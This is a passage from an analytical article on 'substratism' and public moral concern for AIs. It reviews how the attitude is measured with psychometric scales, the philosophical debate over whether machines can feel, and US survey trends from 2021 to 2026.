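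Negative emotions had almost no association with moral exclusion in 2021 (−0.05), but they could matter more now. Pauketat and colleagues note that "clankers" has since spread online as a slur for robots and AIs, so at least some people now express open hostility toward them as a group.

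## The substratism scale

Substratism was the strongest predictor of moral exclusion in the 2021 survey. But the survey measured it with questions from a scale about animals, and people can agree with those questions without being biased against silicon. A scale published in 2026 has better statistical support. Both scales draw on an argument much older than any attempt to measure the attitude.

### Where the idea came from

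In 1960, the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed testing whether a robot has feelings by teaching it English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking it. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) recounts that Watanabe, another contributor to the same proceedings, disagreed, thinking that a machine made of protein might be conscious but that nobody could expect consciousness from vacuum tubes, diodes and transistors. Watanabe offered no proof, "except that it is obvious according to well-disciplined common sense."

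Watanabe's claim was about which materials can support a mind, not about whether a conscious machine would matter less than a conscious animal. The attorney Marshal Willick made a moral claim in a 1983 article about whether the law should treat intelligent computers as persons. He wrote that once machines duplicate human capabilities perfectly, "distinctions may constitute mere prejudice." In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "carbon-chauvinism" objectionable on the same grounds as racism, as long as what a being is made of makes no difference to how it functions or whether it is conscious.

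The word "substratism" seems to have come from activists. O'Toole (2026), in *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced "anti-substratism" to a December 2017 tweet about "Can machines feel?", a talk by Manu Herrán, an associate of the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering. The organization's announcement of the talk argued that electronics mimicking some functions of a brain could plausibly be conscious. So from early on, the word was linked to arguments about whether machines can feel as well as how much their feelings would matter.

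In February 2021, Sentience Institute's *The Importance of Artificial Sentience* listed substratism among the reasons to fear that future sentient machines will suffer. It defined substratism as the unjustified disregard or treatment of beings whose algorithms run on artificial material. The definition paraphrased one by the philosopher Oscar Horta and the views of a small group devoted to the welfare of AI agents. The group was most active in 2014 and 2015, according to EA Forum's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners*.

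The word "unjustified" makes substratism wrong by definition. That suits a campaign but is awkward for a questionnaire, because a researcher would have to decide whether each respondent's view is justified before counting it as substratism. The psychologists who adopted the term dropped "unjustified," although they still used the words "prejudice" or "bias."

### Six questions, then two

The first scale appeared in *Extending Perspective Taking to Nonhuman Animals and Artificial Entities*, which defines substratism as prejudice against an entity based on the substrate in which its mind exists. In the study, 273 people in the United States read about an "emulation," a software model made by scanning a human brain. It worked in a factory under unpleasant conditions that harmed it psychologically, and its owners shut it down when it became obsolete. Participants then rated six statements, closely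 modeled on a speciesism scale, about "artificial beings."

People answered the different items very consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to a set of items are related, was 0.92 out of a possible 1, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.66 between pairs of items. The average score was 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so people disagreed a lot.

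Substratism correlated at −0.67 with moral concern for emulations. In a companion study, speciesism correlated at −0.62 with concern for farmed pigs. By this measure, the new scale predicted concern for emulations about as well as the speciesism scale it was modeled on predicted concern for pigs.

Participants also reported how much empathy the story made them feel. Empathy correlated at −0.46 with substratism and 0.61 with moral concern. With empathy held constant, the implied correlation between substratism and concern is still about −0.55, so the scale evidently measures more than a failure to be moved by the story. The remaining correlation could arise because some participants gave little weight to the emulation's suffering, or because they had a considered belief that there was no suffering, since a reader can feel sorry for a character without thinking that the character exists.

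The experiment tested whether spending a few minutes imagining the emulation's feelings would improve attitudes. People told to do this averaged 3.96 on substratism, compared with 4.16 among those told to stay objective. With about 90 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Pauketat and Anthis used the same six items in their 2021 survey, where alpha was 0.89. For the nationally representative AIMS survey later that year, Pauketat and colleagues kept only two items, which stated that artificial beings "always count for less than humans" morally and that people have "the right to use artificial beings however they want to."

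Neither item mentions feelings. Many of the survey's other moral questions are about "sentient robots/AIs," defined as those that can have experiences such as happiness and suffering. The substratism items are about "artificial beings" in general, so a respondent who pictured a spreadsheet was answering a very different question from one who pictured a digital copy of a person.

### The eight-item scale

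In *Substratism*, Ali Ladak, Janet Pauketat, Jacy Reese Anthis, Steve Loughnan and Matti Wilks report five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants. They sought to build a scale to measure substratism, which they define as the moral devaluation of AIs because of the non-biological material that underlies their thinking and makes up their physical form.

This definition covers only AIs, whereas the 2021 definition would in principle also cover a prejudice against biological minds. It is wider in another way, because it considers what the body is made of as well as the mind. In one version of the experiments on AI consciousness, Emma, the imaginary colleague, had a biological body and a chip for a brain. The 2021 definition would count her as wholly artificial, but under the new one she is a mixed case.

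Study 1 began with a large pool of candidate items. Researchers usually write many more items than they need because it is hard to guess which ones people will understand in the same way. They then use factor analysis to find out how many separate attitudes the answers reflect. In Study 1, a single dimension fitted the answers best. The scale would have needed two scores if denying machines moral worth and feeling entitled to use them had been distinct attitudes. The researchers cut the pool to eight items.

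Some of the items that correlate most strongly with each other in one sample do so partly by chance, so a structure found in that sample may fit new data less well. Studies 2 and 3 therefore tested the eight items on independent samples, and a single dimension again fit the responses. The new scale improves on the earlier one, whose items came from work on animals rather than being selected as the best questions about machines.

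In Studies 2 and 3, substratism was correlated with perceived threat from AI and with how much people interact with AI, but only weakly or not at all with other prejudices. The correlation with interaction has at least two possible explanations. Regular contact with chatbots might change how people value machines, or people's views of machines might affect how willing they are to talk to one. Owning a robot or AI device did not predict moral consideration in the AIMS survey, which is a reason for caution about the first explanation. An experiment that assigned people to use a companion chatbot for some months and measured their substratism before and after would be a much better test.

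### One human or a thousand copies

The substratism scale predicts people's choices as well as their answers to other questionnaires. In Studies 4 and 5, people's scores predicted whether they put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and when donating to charity. The scores also predicted whether people chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition.

The donation and charity information outcomes have the advantage of measuring behavior. They also improve on the 2021 survey, where animal charities were the most popular recipients of donations. But it is hard to tell from either outcome why people hold back. Someone who would care a great deal about a suffering machine but thinks no machine can suffer yet has a good reason to give the money to people or animals suffering today.

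The dilemmas are more revealing because, by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's account, participants imagined exact digital copies of people and pigs that could think, remember, enjoy themselves and suffer just as the biological originals could. When they had to choose, they put one biological human ahead of roughly 1,000 digital ones, and one biological pig ahead of as many digital pigs.

She describes a forced choice but not the numbers participants were offered, and the meaning of the ratio depends on those numbers. If participants chose between one human and exactly 1,000 copies, 1,000 is a minimum, and many of them might have chosen the human over a million. If they worked through increasingly large numbers, 1,000 could be the point at which a typical participant switched, or an average that describes hardly anybody. For example, if half of the participants would switch at two copies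 and half at 500,000, the geometric mean, which researchers often use for answers that vary this widely, would be exactly 1,000.

For one person, such a ratio would depend on the probability *p* that the copies feel what the description says they feel, and the moral weight *w* the person gives to a digital human who does feel it, where 1 is the weight of a biological human. Each copy then counts for *p* × *w*, so the person should switch once there are more than 1/(*p* × *w*) copies. Someone who gives the copies even odds of feeling anything, and full weight if they do, should switch once there are more than two copies. To hold out until 1,000, *p* × *w* must be as low as 0.001. That could mean even odds that the copies feel and one five-hundredth of the weight of a biological human if they do, or full weight and a one-in-a-thousand chance that they feel.

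In Allen and Caviola's experiment, people rated harm to a digital human as 44% as bad as harm to a typical human, which would suggest a ratio of a little over two. This is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 1,000 among the same public, unless the public is deeply split. An average of 44% can come from many people near zero and many others near 100%. In another survey, 44% of participants believed that AI can never have feelings. For them *p* is zero, and no number of copies is enough. A large enough group like this could raise a sample's typical ratio to almost any level, even if everyone else would switch at two or three.

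Aversion to risk could also raise the ratio. If one of the thousand copies feels nothing, then presumably they all feel nothing. By the arithmetic above, a person who gives them a 10% chance of feeling should switch at a ratio of just over ten, but choosing the copies would then carry a 90% chance of protecting nobody who can feel. A cautious person might refuse that gamble at any ratio, and so might make the same choice as someone biased against silicon without sharing the bias.

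Loyalty to their own species might lead people to protect the biological human, but it can't explain the result for pigs, since neither the biological nor the digital pig is human. The similar ratios for humans and pigs suggest that people are responding to the difference between biological and digital, and not only favoring humans. This evidence is weaker if 1,000 was the largest number people could choose, because both ratios would then have stopped there even if people felt very differently about humans and pigs.

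The scale is meant to predict which people will favor biological beings more than other people do. The ratio describes the sample as a whole, so it doesn't directly measure how well the scale works. If almost everybody chose the human, though, the scale would have few differences between people to predict.

### Whether substratism is a bias

The title of the 2026 paper calls substratism a "moral bias." The researchers start from the finding that people grant AIs little moral concern even when the AIs are described as indistinguishable from humans. If an AI's mind is the same as a human's, the obvious remaining difference that could explain the lower concern is the material it is made of.

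The philosophical premise behind this, as stated in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must justify it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) apply this to substrate, arguing that if two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, a difference in substrate cannot give them different moral status, for the same reason that a difference in skin color cannot.

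Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that their principle does not imply that a digital computer could be conscious, and they accept that substrate matters if it affects whether a being can feel. Philosophers attach a similar condition to the case against speciesism. In Lee's summary, the interests of other species matter as much as human interests, other things being equal, but traits that vary between species may still be relevant. In terms of the dilemma, the principle rules out a low *w* but not a low *p*.

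Critics of machine sentience make their case about *p*. In *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, the philosopher Tim Crane (2026) responds to fellow philosopher Jonathan Birch. Both doubt that today's language models are candidates for sentience, but Birch thinks people should take the future possibility seriously, and Crane rejects all three of his reasons. One of Crane's objections is that Birch does not adequately distinguish a simulation from a replica. An artificial heart is a replica because it pumps blood, while even a perfect computer model of a heart pumps nothing. If brains are like hearts in this respect, a digital copy of a person would have no feelings.

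Crane also objects that arguments for AI sentience are circular because they assume the point in dispute, computational functionalism, which is roughly the view that running the right computation is enough to have a mind. The same objection applies to the experiments with digital humans, and participants who doubted that the copies could suffer may simply agree with Crane.

Watanabe objects to computation rather than to silicon. He distinguishes an artificial mind from today's computational AI, which leaves room for an artificial mind of some other kind. Evers, in *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, raises the question of material more directly, arguing that Birch and Kristin Andrews have not sufficiently addressed what the change from carbon to silicon might mean for sentience. Her position is more modest than Watanabe's because she leaves open whether the material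 matters.

These replies show that low concern for machines need not be a bias, but they don't justify certainty that machines can't be sentient. The 2021 Sentience Institute article reports a search that found 22 academic works commenting on whether artificial sentience is possible or will occur. Twelve concluded that it probably is or will, one that it probably is not, and nine were mixed or unclear. People who write about artificial sentience may be unusually open to it, so the count doesn't prove that machines can feel, but putting the chance at zero contradicts what most of these works concluded.

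The replies also don't justify a low *w*. Suppose Crane is right that no computer ever feels anything. Someone who would disregard a computer's agony even if it were real would then never wrong a computer, but only because no computer could be wronged.

A better defense of a low *w* might appeal to relationships. People generally think it acceptable to save their own child before a stranger, without believing that the stranger intrinsically matters less, and they might claim the same right to favor fellow biological humans. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention that some philosophers tie moral status partly to a being's relationships or to the kind of being it is. But this defense is much less convincing when the choice is between one pig and a thousand digital pigs, since most people have no special tie to either.

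People seem biased if they accept that a machine feels pain but give that pain less weight because it is a machine's. Doubting that the machine feels pain is bias only if no evidence would change their minds, or if they doubt it because that is convenient.

### Devaluation and doubt in the answers

The definition in *Substratism* refers only to devaluation, but devaluation is harder to separate from other beliefs in people's answers. The table shows how people with different beliefs would probably respond to the first of the two AIMS items, which is also one of the six items from 2021.

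| Belief | "Artificial beings always count for less" | Bias against the material? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can feel, but their pain matters less because of what they are made of | Agree | Yes |
| Machines can never feel, though equal pain would matter equally | Agree | No |
| Humans matter more than every other kind of being | Agree | Not specifically |
| Beings that somebody designed matter less, whatever they are made of | Agree | No |
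| No current machine can feel, but a future one might, and would then matter equally | Disagree | No |

Four of these five people agree with the item, but only one of them is biased against silicon. The word "always" helps separate people who doubt that today's machines can feel from people who think no machine ever could. But people who think no machine could ever feel give the same answer as people who accept that one could and don't care.

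The third row is a problem because the item compares artificial beings with humans, who differ from machines in species as well as material. The fourth is a problem because "artificial" means that somebody made the being, whatever its material. Watanabe called a conscious machine made of protein a "man-made animal," which would be an artificial being with no silicon in it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat discrimination by origin as a separate error from discrimination by material, with its own principle, but the item combines the two.

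The single dimension found in Study 1 does not show whether the scale measures doubt that machines can feel, devaluation of machines, or both. If every item measured the sum of a person's doubt and devaluation, in equal parts, people who scored high on one item would score high on the rest, and factor analysis would find one dimension even though two attitudes produced it. Repeating the analysis in new samples would give the same result. Two people could also get the same score for different reasons. One might be sure that machines feel but give them 30% of the weight of a human, while the other might give them full weight but only a 30% chance of feeling.

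In the 2021 survey, people who scored higher on substratism tended to expect future AIs to have less of a mind. This suggests that doubt about AI minds affects the scores, although people may also deny minds to beings they have already decided to disregard.

The dilemmas suggest devaluation instead, but they cannot rule out doubt either. The scale predicted choices there as well, and in Hossenfelder's description the digital humans and pigs had the same capacity for pain as the originals. If participants accepted this, doubt cannot explain their choices, and the scale must be measuring some devaluation. But many people do not accept such descriptions, as the low ratings of Emma's feelings showed.

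Conditional items would separate the two better. Researchers could ask people to rate a statement such as "If a machine felt exactly the same pain as a pig, its pain would matter less," and ask separately how likely it is that any machine could feel pain. Comparing the machine with a pig would keep loyalty to humans from affecting the answer.

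## How well the measures of moral concern work

Pauketat and Anthis predicted moral exclusion of AIs far better than moral expansiveness, although both are meant to capture moral concern. A predictor's apparent strength therefore depends a good deal on how researchers measure concern. The table gives a sample question for each of the main measures, some paraphrased.

| Measure | Sample question |
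|---|---|
| Moral Expansiveness Scale | In which circle of moral concern does this entity belong? |
| Scope of justice (moral exclusion) | "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too." |
| Support for rights policies | "No cruel punishment or treatment should be inflicted on completely autonomous robots/AI." |
| Perceived moral patiency | "This robot should be respected." |
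| Wrongness | How morally wrong would it be to harm this AI? |
| Donation | How much of your $2 bonus would you like to give to one of these charities? |

The Moral Expansiveness Scale is the most general measure. In *Moral Expansiveness*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2016) asked people to place each of 30 entities, from family members to coral reefs, in one of four zones. The inner circle is for entities whose welfare people feel personally responsible for. They feel less responsible for those in the outer circle and the "fringes of moral concern." The fourth zone is for entities for which concern would be "extreme or nonsensical." Each placement scores from 3 points for the inner circle to 0 for the fourth zone, so totals range from 0 to 90. The average in the first study was 44.

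None of the 30 entities was a machine. An early version included objects such as rocks, but Crimston and colleagues dropped them because most participants struggled to think about their moral standing. The version in the 2021 survey had 12 entities, including a robot and an AI, and some people may have had the same difficulty with these.

People may also give an entity a low placement even if they think it can be wronged. On average, participants placed villains further out than plants, though few people doubt that a murderer can suffer. People might similarly exclude an AI because it seems dangerous rather than because it seems to feel nothing.

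Banks and Bowman designed their perceived moral patiency scale for social robots. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024) lists its 18 items, three each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. Some items are close to moral concern, such as "This robot should be helped to achieve its goals." Others are further from it, because a person can admire a robot for its skills without thinking that its interests matter, and few people think that an infant "should be obeyed," although infants are clearly moral patients.

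Questions about wrongness are short enough to repeat many times, as in the conjoint experiment, where participants chose which of two AIs it would be more wrong to harm. But people can think it wrong to harm a robot without being concerned for the robot. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis and colleagues report that 61% of US adults in a 2023 survey agreed that torturing robots/AIs is wrong, while only 36% agreed that robots/AIs deserve to be in the moral circle. Part of this gap may come from the phrase "moral circle," which the survey did not define. Some of it probably comes from people who object to torture because they think it shows bad character in the torturer.

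Donations have the advantage of costing people something. However, none of the five organizations that participants in the 2021 survey could choose from works mainly on behalf of AIs. Two were animal and conservation charities, and the other three work on long-term risks or on reducing suffering. The strongest predictor of giving was a diet that restricts animal products.

### Reliability and validity

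A reliable measure gives consistent results, both across its items and over time. The full Moral Expansiveness Scale was consistent across items, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92. To test consistency over time, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, cut the scale to 10 entities and gave it to 307 people twice, five weeks apart. The two scores correlated at 0.61, so people's positions relative to one another shifted quite a lot. Reliability also varies between samples. Alpha for the short form was 0.84 in the pilot study, but *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* reports 0.58 in one sample and 0.76 in another.

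Random error in a score is unrelated to other measures, so it weakens observed correlations. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For example, if a perfectly measured trait had a true correlation of 0.50 with moral expansiveness, measuring moral expansiveness with a reliability of 0.61 would produce an observed correlation of about 0.39. Answers to a single question about wrongness usually contain more random error than scores on a long scale, and researchers can't calculate alpha for one question.

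A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing, so it also needs predictive validity, which means that its scores predict what they should, ideally behavior. In the 2018 study, participants imagined an evil dictator who threatened various groups of people, chimpanzees, redwood trees and coral reefs, and said how many would have to be at risk before they would sacrifice their own lives. Willingness to do so correlated with the full scale at 0.24 and with the short form at 0.27. These sacrifices were hypothetical. In the 2021 survey, which involved real money, moral expansiveness correlated with donations at 0.17.

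Discriminant validity means that a measure isn't closely related to things it isn't supposed to measure. The short form passed an easy test of this, correlating at 0.02 to 0.04 with extraversion, emotional stability and self-esteem.

Pauketat and Anthis had trouble measuring willingness to act for AI rights. Three items were actions in favor of AIs, such as joining "an online campaign against the discrimination of robots/AI." Three others were meant to count against AI rights, such as signing a petition to protect people from harmful robots and AIs. But people who were more willing to take the first kind of action also tended to be more willing to take the second. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that the wording confused people, and they dropped the second set. Another explanation is that some people like petitions and campaigns in general, in which case the three remaining items partly measure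 that too.

Measurement invariance means that a scale works the same way for different groups, times or targets. Suppose that people in two countries are equally concerned about robots, but in one country the word "obeyed" sounds so extreme that everyone rates that item of the moral patiency scale 2 points lower. That country's average would then be 0.67 points lower on the three authority items and 0.11 points lower on all 18 items, even though people in both countries are equally concerned.

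To rule this out, researchers check whether the items form the same factors in both groups, whether each item is equally closely tied to its factor, and whether people with the same level of concern give the same answer to each item regardless of group. Comparing averages requires all three, but comparing correlations requires only the first two. The moral patiency scale meets 12 of the 13 guidelines in the HRI Scale Database's quality checklist, but the checklist doesn't require any of these tests of invariance.

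### How the outcomes in one survey relate

Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree. The 2021 survey is well suited to checking this because the same 283 people answered nearly all the kinds of question described above. The table shows correlations between the outcomes. Correlations with moral exclusion are mostly negative because a high exclusion score means low concern.

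| Outcome | Moral exclusion | Moral expansiveness | Money donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for AI rights policies | −0.81 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Willingness to act for AI rights | −0.80 | 0.24 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| Value of future AIs' feelings | −0.77 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Value of current AIs' feelings | −0.59 | 0.24 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Mind seen in future AIs | −0.58 | 0.16 | 0.09 (n.s.) |
| Mind seen in current AIs | −0.41 | 0.08 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) |
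| Moral expansiveness | −0.26 | – | 0.17 |
| Money donated | −0.15 | 0.17 | – |

Moral exclusion, policy support and willingness to act seem to measure nearly the same attitude. After correction for unreliability, exclusion would correlate at about −0.90 with policy support and −0.87 with willingness to act. Some of this overlap may come from people who tend to agree with any statement, since most items in all three measures favored AIs. Either way, the same predictors explained 70%, 63% and 66% of the variance in these outcomes, and the overlap makes those results closer to one finding than to three.

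Moral expansiveness and exclusion share only about 7% of their variance. Unreliability can't explain this, because the correlation is still only about −0.30 after correcting for it. The likely reason is that most of the entities in the moral expansiveness scale were not machines, so a person who cares deeply about refugees and coral reefs but not about robots can score high.

The donations shared only about 2% of their variance with exclusion. People may be less generous to AIs in practice than in questionnaires, but the charities on offer make this hard to judge. A single donation is also a noisy measure, since it depends on how much the person needs the money. But even if only half of the variation in donations was reliable, the corrected correlation would still be only about −0.22.

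Pauketat and Anthis also ran an exploratory factor analysis on 38 items from eight of the outcomes, leaving out donations. They tried models with one to six factors, and six fitted best:

- Practical consideration: moral exclusion, willingness to act, policy support and the value of future AIs' feelings.
- Comfortable expansion: moral concern for most of the people and animals in the moral expansiveness questions.
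- Novel expansion: moral concern for robots, AIs and apple trees.
- Current emotion: the feelings people see in current AIs, and how much those feelings are worth.
- Future emotion: the feelings people expect future AIs to have.
- Cognition: the thinking people see in current and future AIs.

They then grouped these factors into three broader dimensions. Practical consideration is its own dimension, the two kinds of expansion form "psychological expansion," and the last three factors form "mind perception."

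The three dimensions are a sensible way to organize the outcomes, but they are an interpretation rather than a statistical result. A three-factor model fitted much worse than the six-factor one, with a Tucker-Lewis index of 0.68 compared with 0.88. Researchers usually look for at least 0.90. The sample was also small, with about seven people per item, while the checklist for robot scales recommends ten. Finally, the dimensions roughly match the response formats. People rated minds on sliders from 0 to 100, sorted entities into circles, and agreed or disagreed with statements about rights, so some of the factors may partly reflect how people use each format.

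The conclusion about a predictor can depend on which outcome is used. Substratism had a coefficient of 0.48 for moral exclusion and −0.18 for moral expansiveness, but the latter was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Predictors that repeat the outcome

A predictor can look strong because its questions resemble those used to measure the outcome. If two three-item questionnaires share one item, and the items are otherwise unrelated, their scores will have a correlation of 0.33. Similar items can also raise the correlation. For example, the substratism item "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans" is very nearly a statement of low moral concern.

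The published results for moral exclusion can be used to estimate how much of the explained variance might come from predictors that repeat the outcome measure. Adding the five technological predictors raised the variance explained by 20 percentage points, to 64%. Judging by its test statistic, substratism alone accounted for between 14 and 15 of those points. Positive emotions accounted for nearly all of the roughly 5 points added last. Without substratism and the emotions, the model would explain about 50% of the variance instead of 70%. That 20-point difference isn't necessarily spurious, since a bias against silicon could cause exclusion, but this survey can't separate such an effect from repetition between the measures.

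The same problem affects some results for perceived mind. People's tendency to anthropomorphize predicted how much mind they saw in current AIs, but one question used to measure that tendency was whether the average robot has consciousness.

Researchers can reduce the overlap between a scale and the outcomes it is used to predict by rewording the scale. The first instructions for the Moral Expansiveness Scale mentioned personal sacrifice, and some of the outcomes Crimston and colleagues wanted to predict were also about willingness to make sacrifices. They later replaced sacrifice with personal responsibility. The 2018 study used the reworded version, so its correlations with self-sacrifice are more trustworthy than if it had used the original wording.

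### Questions about sentient AI

Many survey questions ask about "sentient robots/AIs," but many respondents doubt that AI can be sentient. In the main 2023 AIMS survey, 24% of US adults said that AI could never be sentient and 38% weren't sure. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a 2024 survey, the public's median estimates were a 5% chance that AI already had subjective experience and a 25% chance that it never would.

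People who think sentient AI is impossible may answer survey questions about it hypothetically, or they may disagree with any statement about protecting it because they think there is nothing to protect. In the survey results, disagreement for that reason looks the same as indifference to suffering. In the AIMS survey, about 76% agreed that torturing sentient robots/AIs is wrong, and 24% thought AI could never be sentient. If that 24% had all disagreed, everyone else would have had to agree, so quite a few of the 24% probably accepted the hypothetical. Others in that group may have chosen "no opinion."

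The public appears more concerned about AIs when survey statements describe them as "sentient". Anthis and colleagues compared agreement with ten statements about sentient AIs and with the same statements about AIs in general, which a separate sample rated later in 2023. Agreement was 12 percentage points higher on average for sentient AIs. The difference ranged from 3 points, for supporting campaigns against exploitation, to 19 points, for saying it is wrong to physically damage AIs without their consent.

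The word may not explain the whole difference between the two surveys. Both also asked three identically worded questions about banning technologies such as sentient AI, and support for the bans differed by about 5 to 8 points between the surveys. The later survey had more questions about risks to humans, which may have made people warier of AI.

The hypothetical wording can weaken or strengthen the associations with predictors. If skeptics accept the hypothetical, they can express concern despite seeing no mind in machines, so perceived mind will predict concern less well. If they reject it, their disagreement will partly reflect their skepticism, so the results will overstate how well perceived mind predicts concern.

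It is better to ask about belief and moral judgment separately. In the 2024 survey, people judged how to treat an AI that they were confident had subjective experience. They also said how confident they would need to be before granting an AI at least some moral consideration, and the median was 67%. Someone could therefore favor strong protections for AIs that feel and, without contradiction, have no moral concern for today's chatbots.

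### One label for very different systems

The 2021 survey used "robots/AI" to cover physical robots, programs and digital copies of brains, including ones that do not exist yet, but people feel differently about these. When Anthis and colleagues asked how much moral concern people should show for 11 kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, the average was highest for exact digital copies of human brains (3.43) and lowest for video game characters (2.46). Human-like companion robots averaged 3.34 and machine-like cleaning robots 2.66.

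If each respondent pictured one of the 11 kinds of AI at random, a correlation of 0.40 between some trait and moral concern would fall only to about 0.39. The drop is small because the standard deviation of the answers for each kind was about 1.2 points, which is large compared with the differences between the averages.

The label matters more if a trait affects what people picture. Suppose science fiction fans think of digital brains and everyone else thinks of cleaning robots, but the two groups are the same size and would feel the same about any particular machine. Being a fan would then correlate at about 0.30 with moral concern. Real differences in what people picture are surely less extreme. But the coefficient for science fiction identity in the 2021 survey was only 0.36 in size, so even smaller differences could account for a fair part of it.

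People may also have different periods in mind when they answer general questions about AIs. In the 2021 survey, moral exclusion was more closely related to how much people valued the feelings of future AIs than of current ones, which suggests that many were thinking of future machines. However, most ratings of current AIs' feelings were near the bottom of the scale. This tends to weaken correlations, so it could also explain the difference.

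A robot's shape may matter less than these results imply. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* analyzed 1,395 stories that 465 people told about how humans might treat robots well or badly, and found that signs of moral patiency were largely the same across robot shapes. But these were all social robots, a much narrower category than "robots/AI."

Researchers sometimes blur the line between AI and robots too. Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, studied image-generating programs that have no body, but often used "AI" and "robots" as synonyms. In their study, interacting with AI-generated art had no significant effect on the moral standing people gave the program. This result applies to image generators, and people might well react differently to a robot that painted in front of them.

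## National surveys repeated from 2021 to 2026

The nonprofit research organization Sentience Institute has repeated its AIMS survey to track whether moral concern for AI is growing or shrinking. It first ran the survey a year before ChatGPT came out. Its *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) summarizes all five waves. The researchers asked new respondents the same 86 questions each time, surveying 1,232 US adults in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026.

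The respondents come from large online panels, and the researchers weight the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points. A change between two waves has a larger margin, usually 4 or 5 points for the questions below, because both figures are uncertain.

### Less respect, more fear

The table compares the 2021 results that Pauketat and colleagues published with 2026 results from Sentience Institute and from a 404 Media news article, *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026).

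| Statement | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect | 75% | 64% |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle | 48% | 37% |
| I support welfare standards that protect sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| I support legal rights for sentient AIs | 37% | 31% |
| I support a global ban on developing AI sentience | 58% | 69% |
| AIs should be subservient to humans | 80% | 85% |
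| AIs may be harmful to future generations | 69% | 82% |
| Some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |

The two 11-point drops are too large to be due to chance, even in a survey with 86 questions. The 6-point drop in support for legal rights is less certain.

Gault describes the harm question as being about sentient machines, but the 69% who agreed in 2021 were responding to a statement about "robots/AIs" in general. Because the statement was only that they "may" be harmful, a person who thinks serious harm is possible but unlikely could also agree with it.

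Support for a ban on sentient AI rose to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. People may support a ban to protect humans from sentient machines or to protect the machines from suffering, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean more hostility to AI. In 2021, caution about developing sentient AI was uncorrelated with moral consideration of it.

The 2023 results appeared to show the opposite. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, reports that moral concern rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. It cites as an example the 71% of people who thought sentient AIs deserve respect, but that share was 4 points lower than in 2021. The increase was in how much concern people said they should show for particular kinds of AI. For exact digital copies of human brains, for instance, the average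 rose from 3.33 to 3.43 on a five-point scale.

In their report on the 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues compared results on 93 questions and indices with those from 2021 and found significant changes in only nine. The only significant rise in moral concern they mention was for animal-like companion robots. Support for welfare standards and agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect both fell, though not significantly. With data from three more waves, the fall in agreement about respect looks like the start of a longer decline.

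### Perceived minds did not follow the same path

Moral concern for AIs fell without a matching fall in perceived mind, so seeing less mind in AIs does not appear to explain the decline. The share of respondents who thought that some existing AI is sentient barely changed. Respondents also rated the capacities of current AIs from 0 to 100, and in 2021 the averages were 34 for having feelings, 34 for experiencing emotions, 51 for being rational and 63 for thinking analytically. According to Sentience Institute, the ratings for feelings and emotions had risen by 2023 but were back at their 2021 levels by 2026.

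The average of the four ratings may have already returned to its 2021 level by late 2024. It was 45.5 in 2021 and 45.6 then. The 2024 average is unweighted, though, and ratings of thinking may have stayed high while ratings of feeling fell.

Between 2021 and 2023, perceived mind rose while respect slipped. Over the full five years, perceived mind ended roughly where it began, while respect fell 11 points. This is consistent with the experiments in which describing an AI as sentient raised moral concern, because perceived mind can strongly affect concern and still not explain a decline during which it hardly changed. The decline needs another explanation, and rising fear is the obvious candidate.

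The steady ratings are surprising because each wave asked about the AIs that existed at the time. A respondent in 2021 might have been thinking of Alexa or a robot vacuum. By 2026, the obvious examples were chatbots that can talk for hours about their supposed inner lives, yet people attributed no more feeling to AIs than in 2021.

In 2024, 45% said that no current AI is sentient and 38% were not sure. Many people could move from "not sure" to "no" without changing the share who say "yes." That shift could lower support for protecting sentient AIs if those people take the question about protection to be about today's chatbots.

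### What new respondents can and can't show

Repeated cross-sections, which survey different people each time, can show that the US public became less willing to say that sentient AIs deserve respect, but not how many individuals changed their minds. A drop of 11 percentage points could mean that 11% of people stopped agreeing and nobody started, or that 30% stopped and 19% started, in which case opinions would be far less settled. Only a panel study, which surveys the same people again, could distinguish between these possibilities.

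The adult population also changes as some people die and others turn 18, but this is unlikely to explain the decline. Younger people were more supportive of protecting AIs in the earlier waves, so if they keep their views as they age, the arrival of new adults should have raised support slightly.

People with no opinion are a more serious problem. The researchers exclude them when calculating agreement, and in 2021 they made up about 17% of answers on how to treat sentient AIs, so the 75% who favored respect were only about 62% of all respondents. Agreement would fall to 64% once the share with no opinion dropped from 17% to 3%, if everyone who formed an opinion disagreed and nobody else changed theirs. It is unlikely that all of them disagreed, but if they disagreed more often than people who already had an opinion, that could explain part of the decline.

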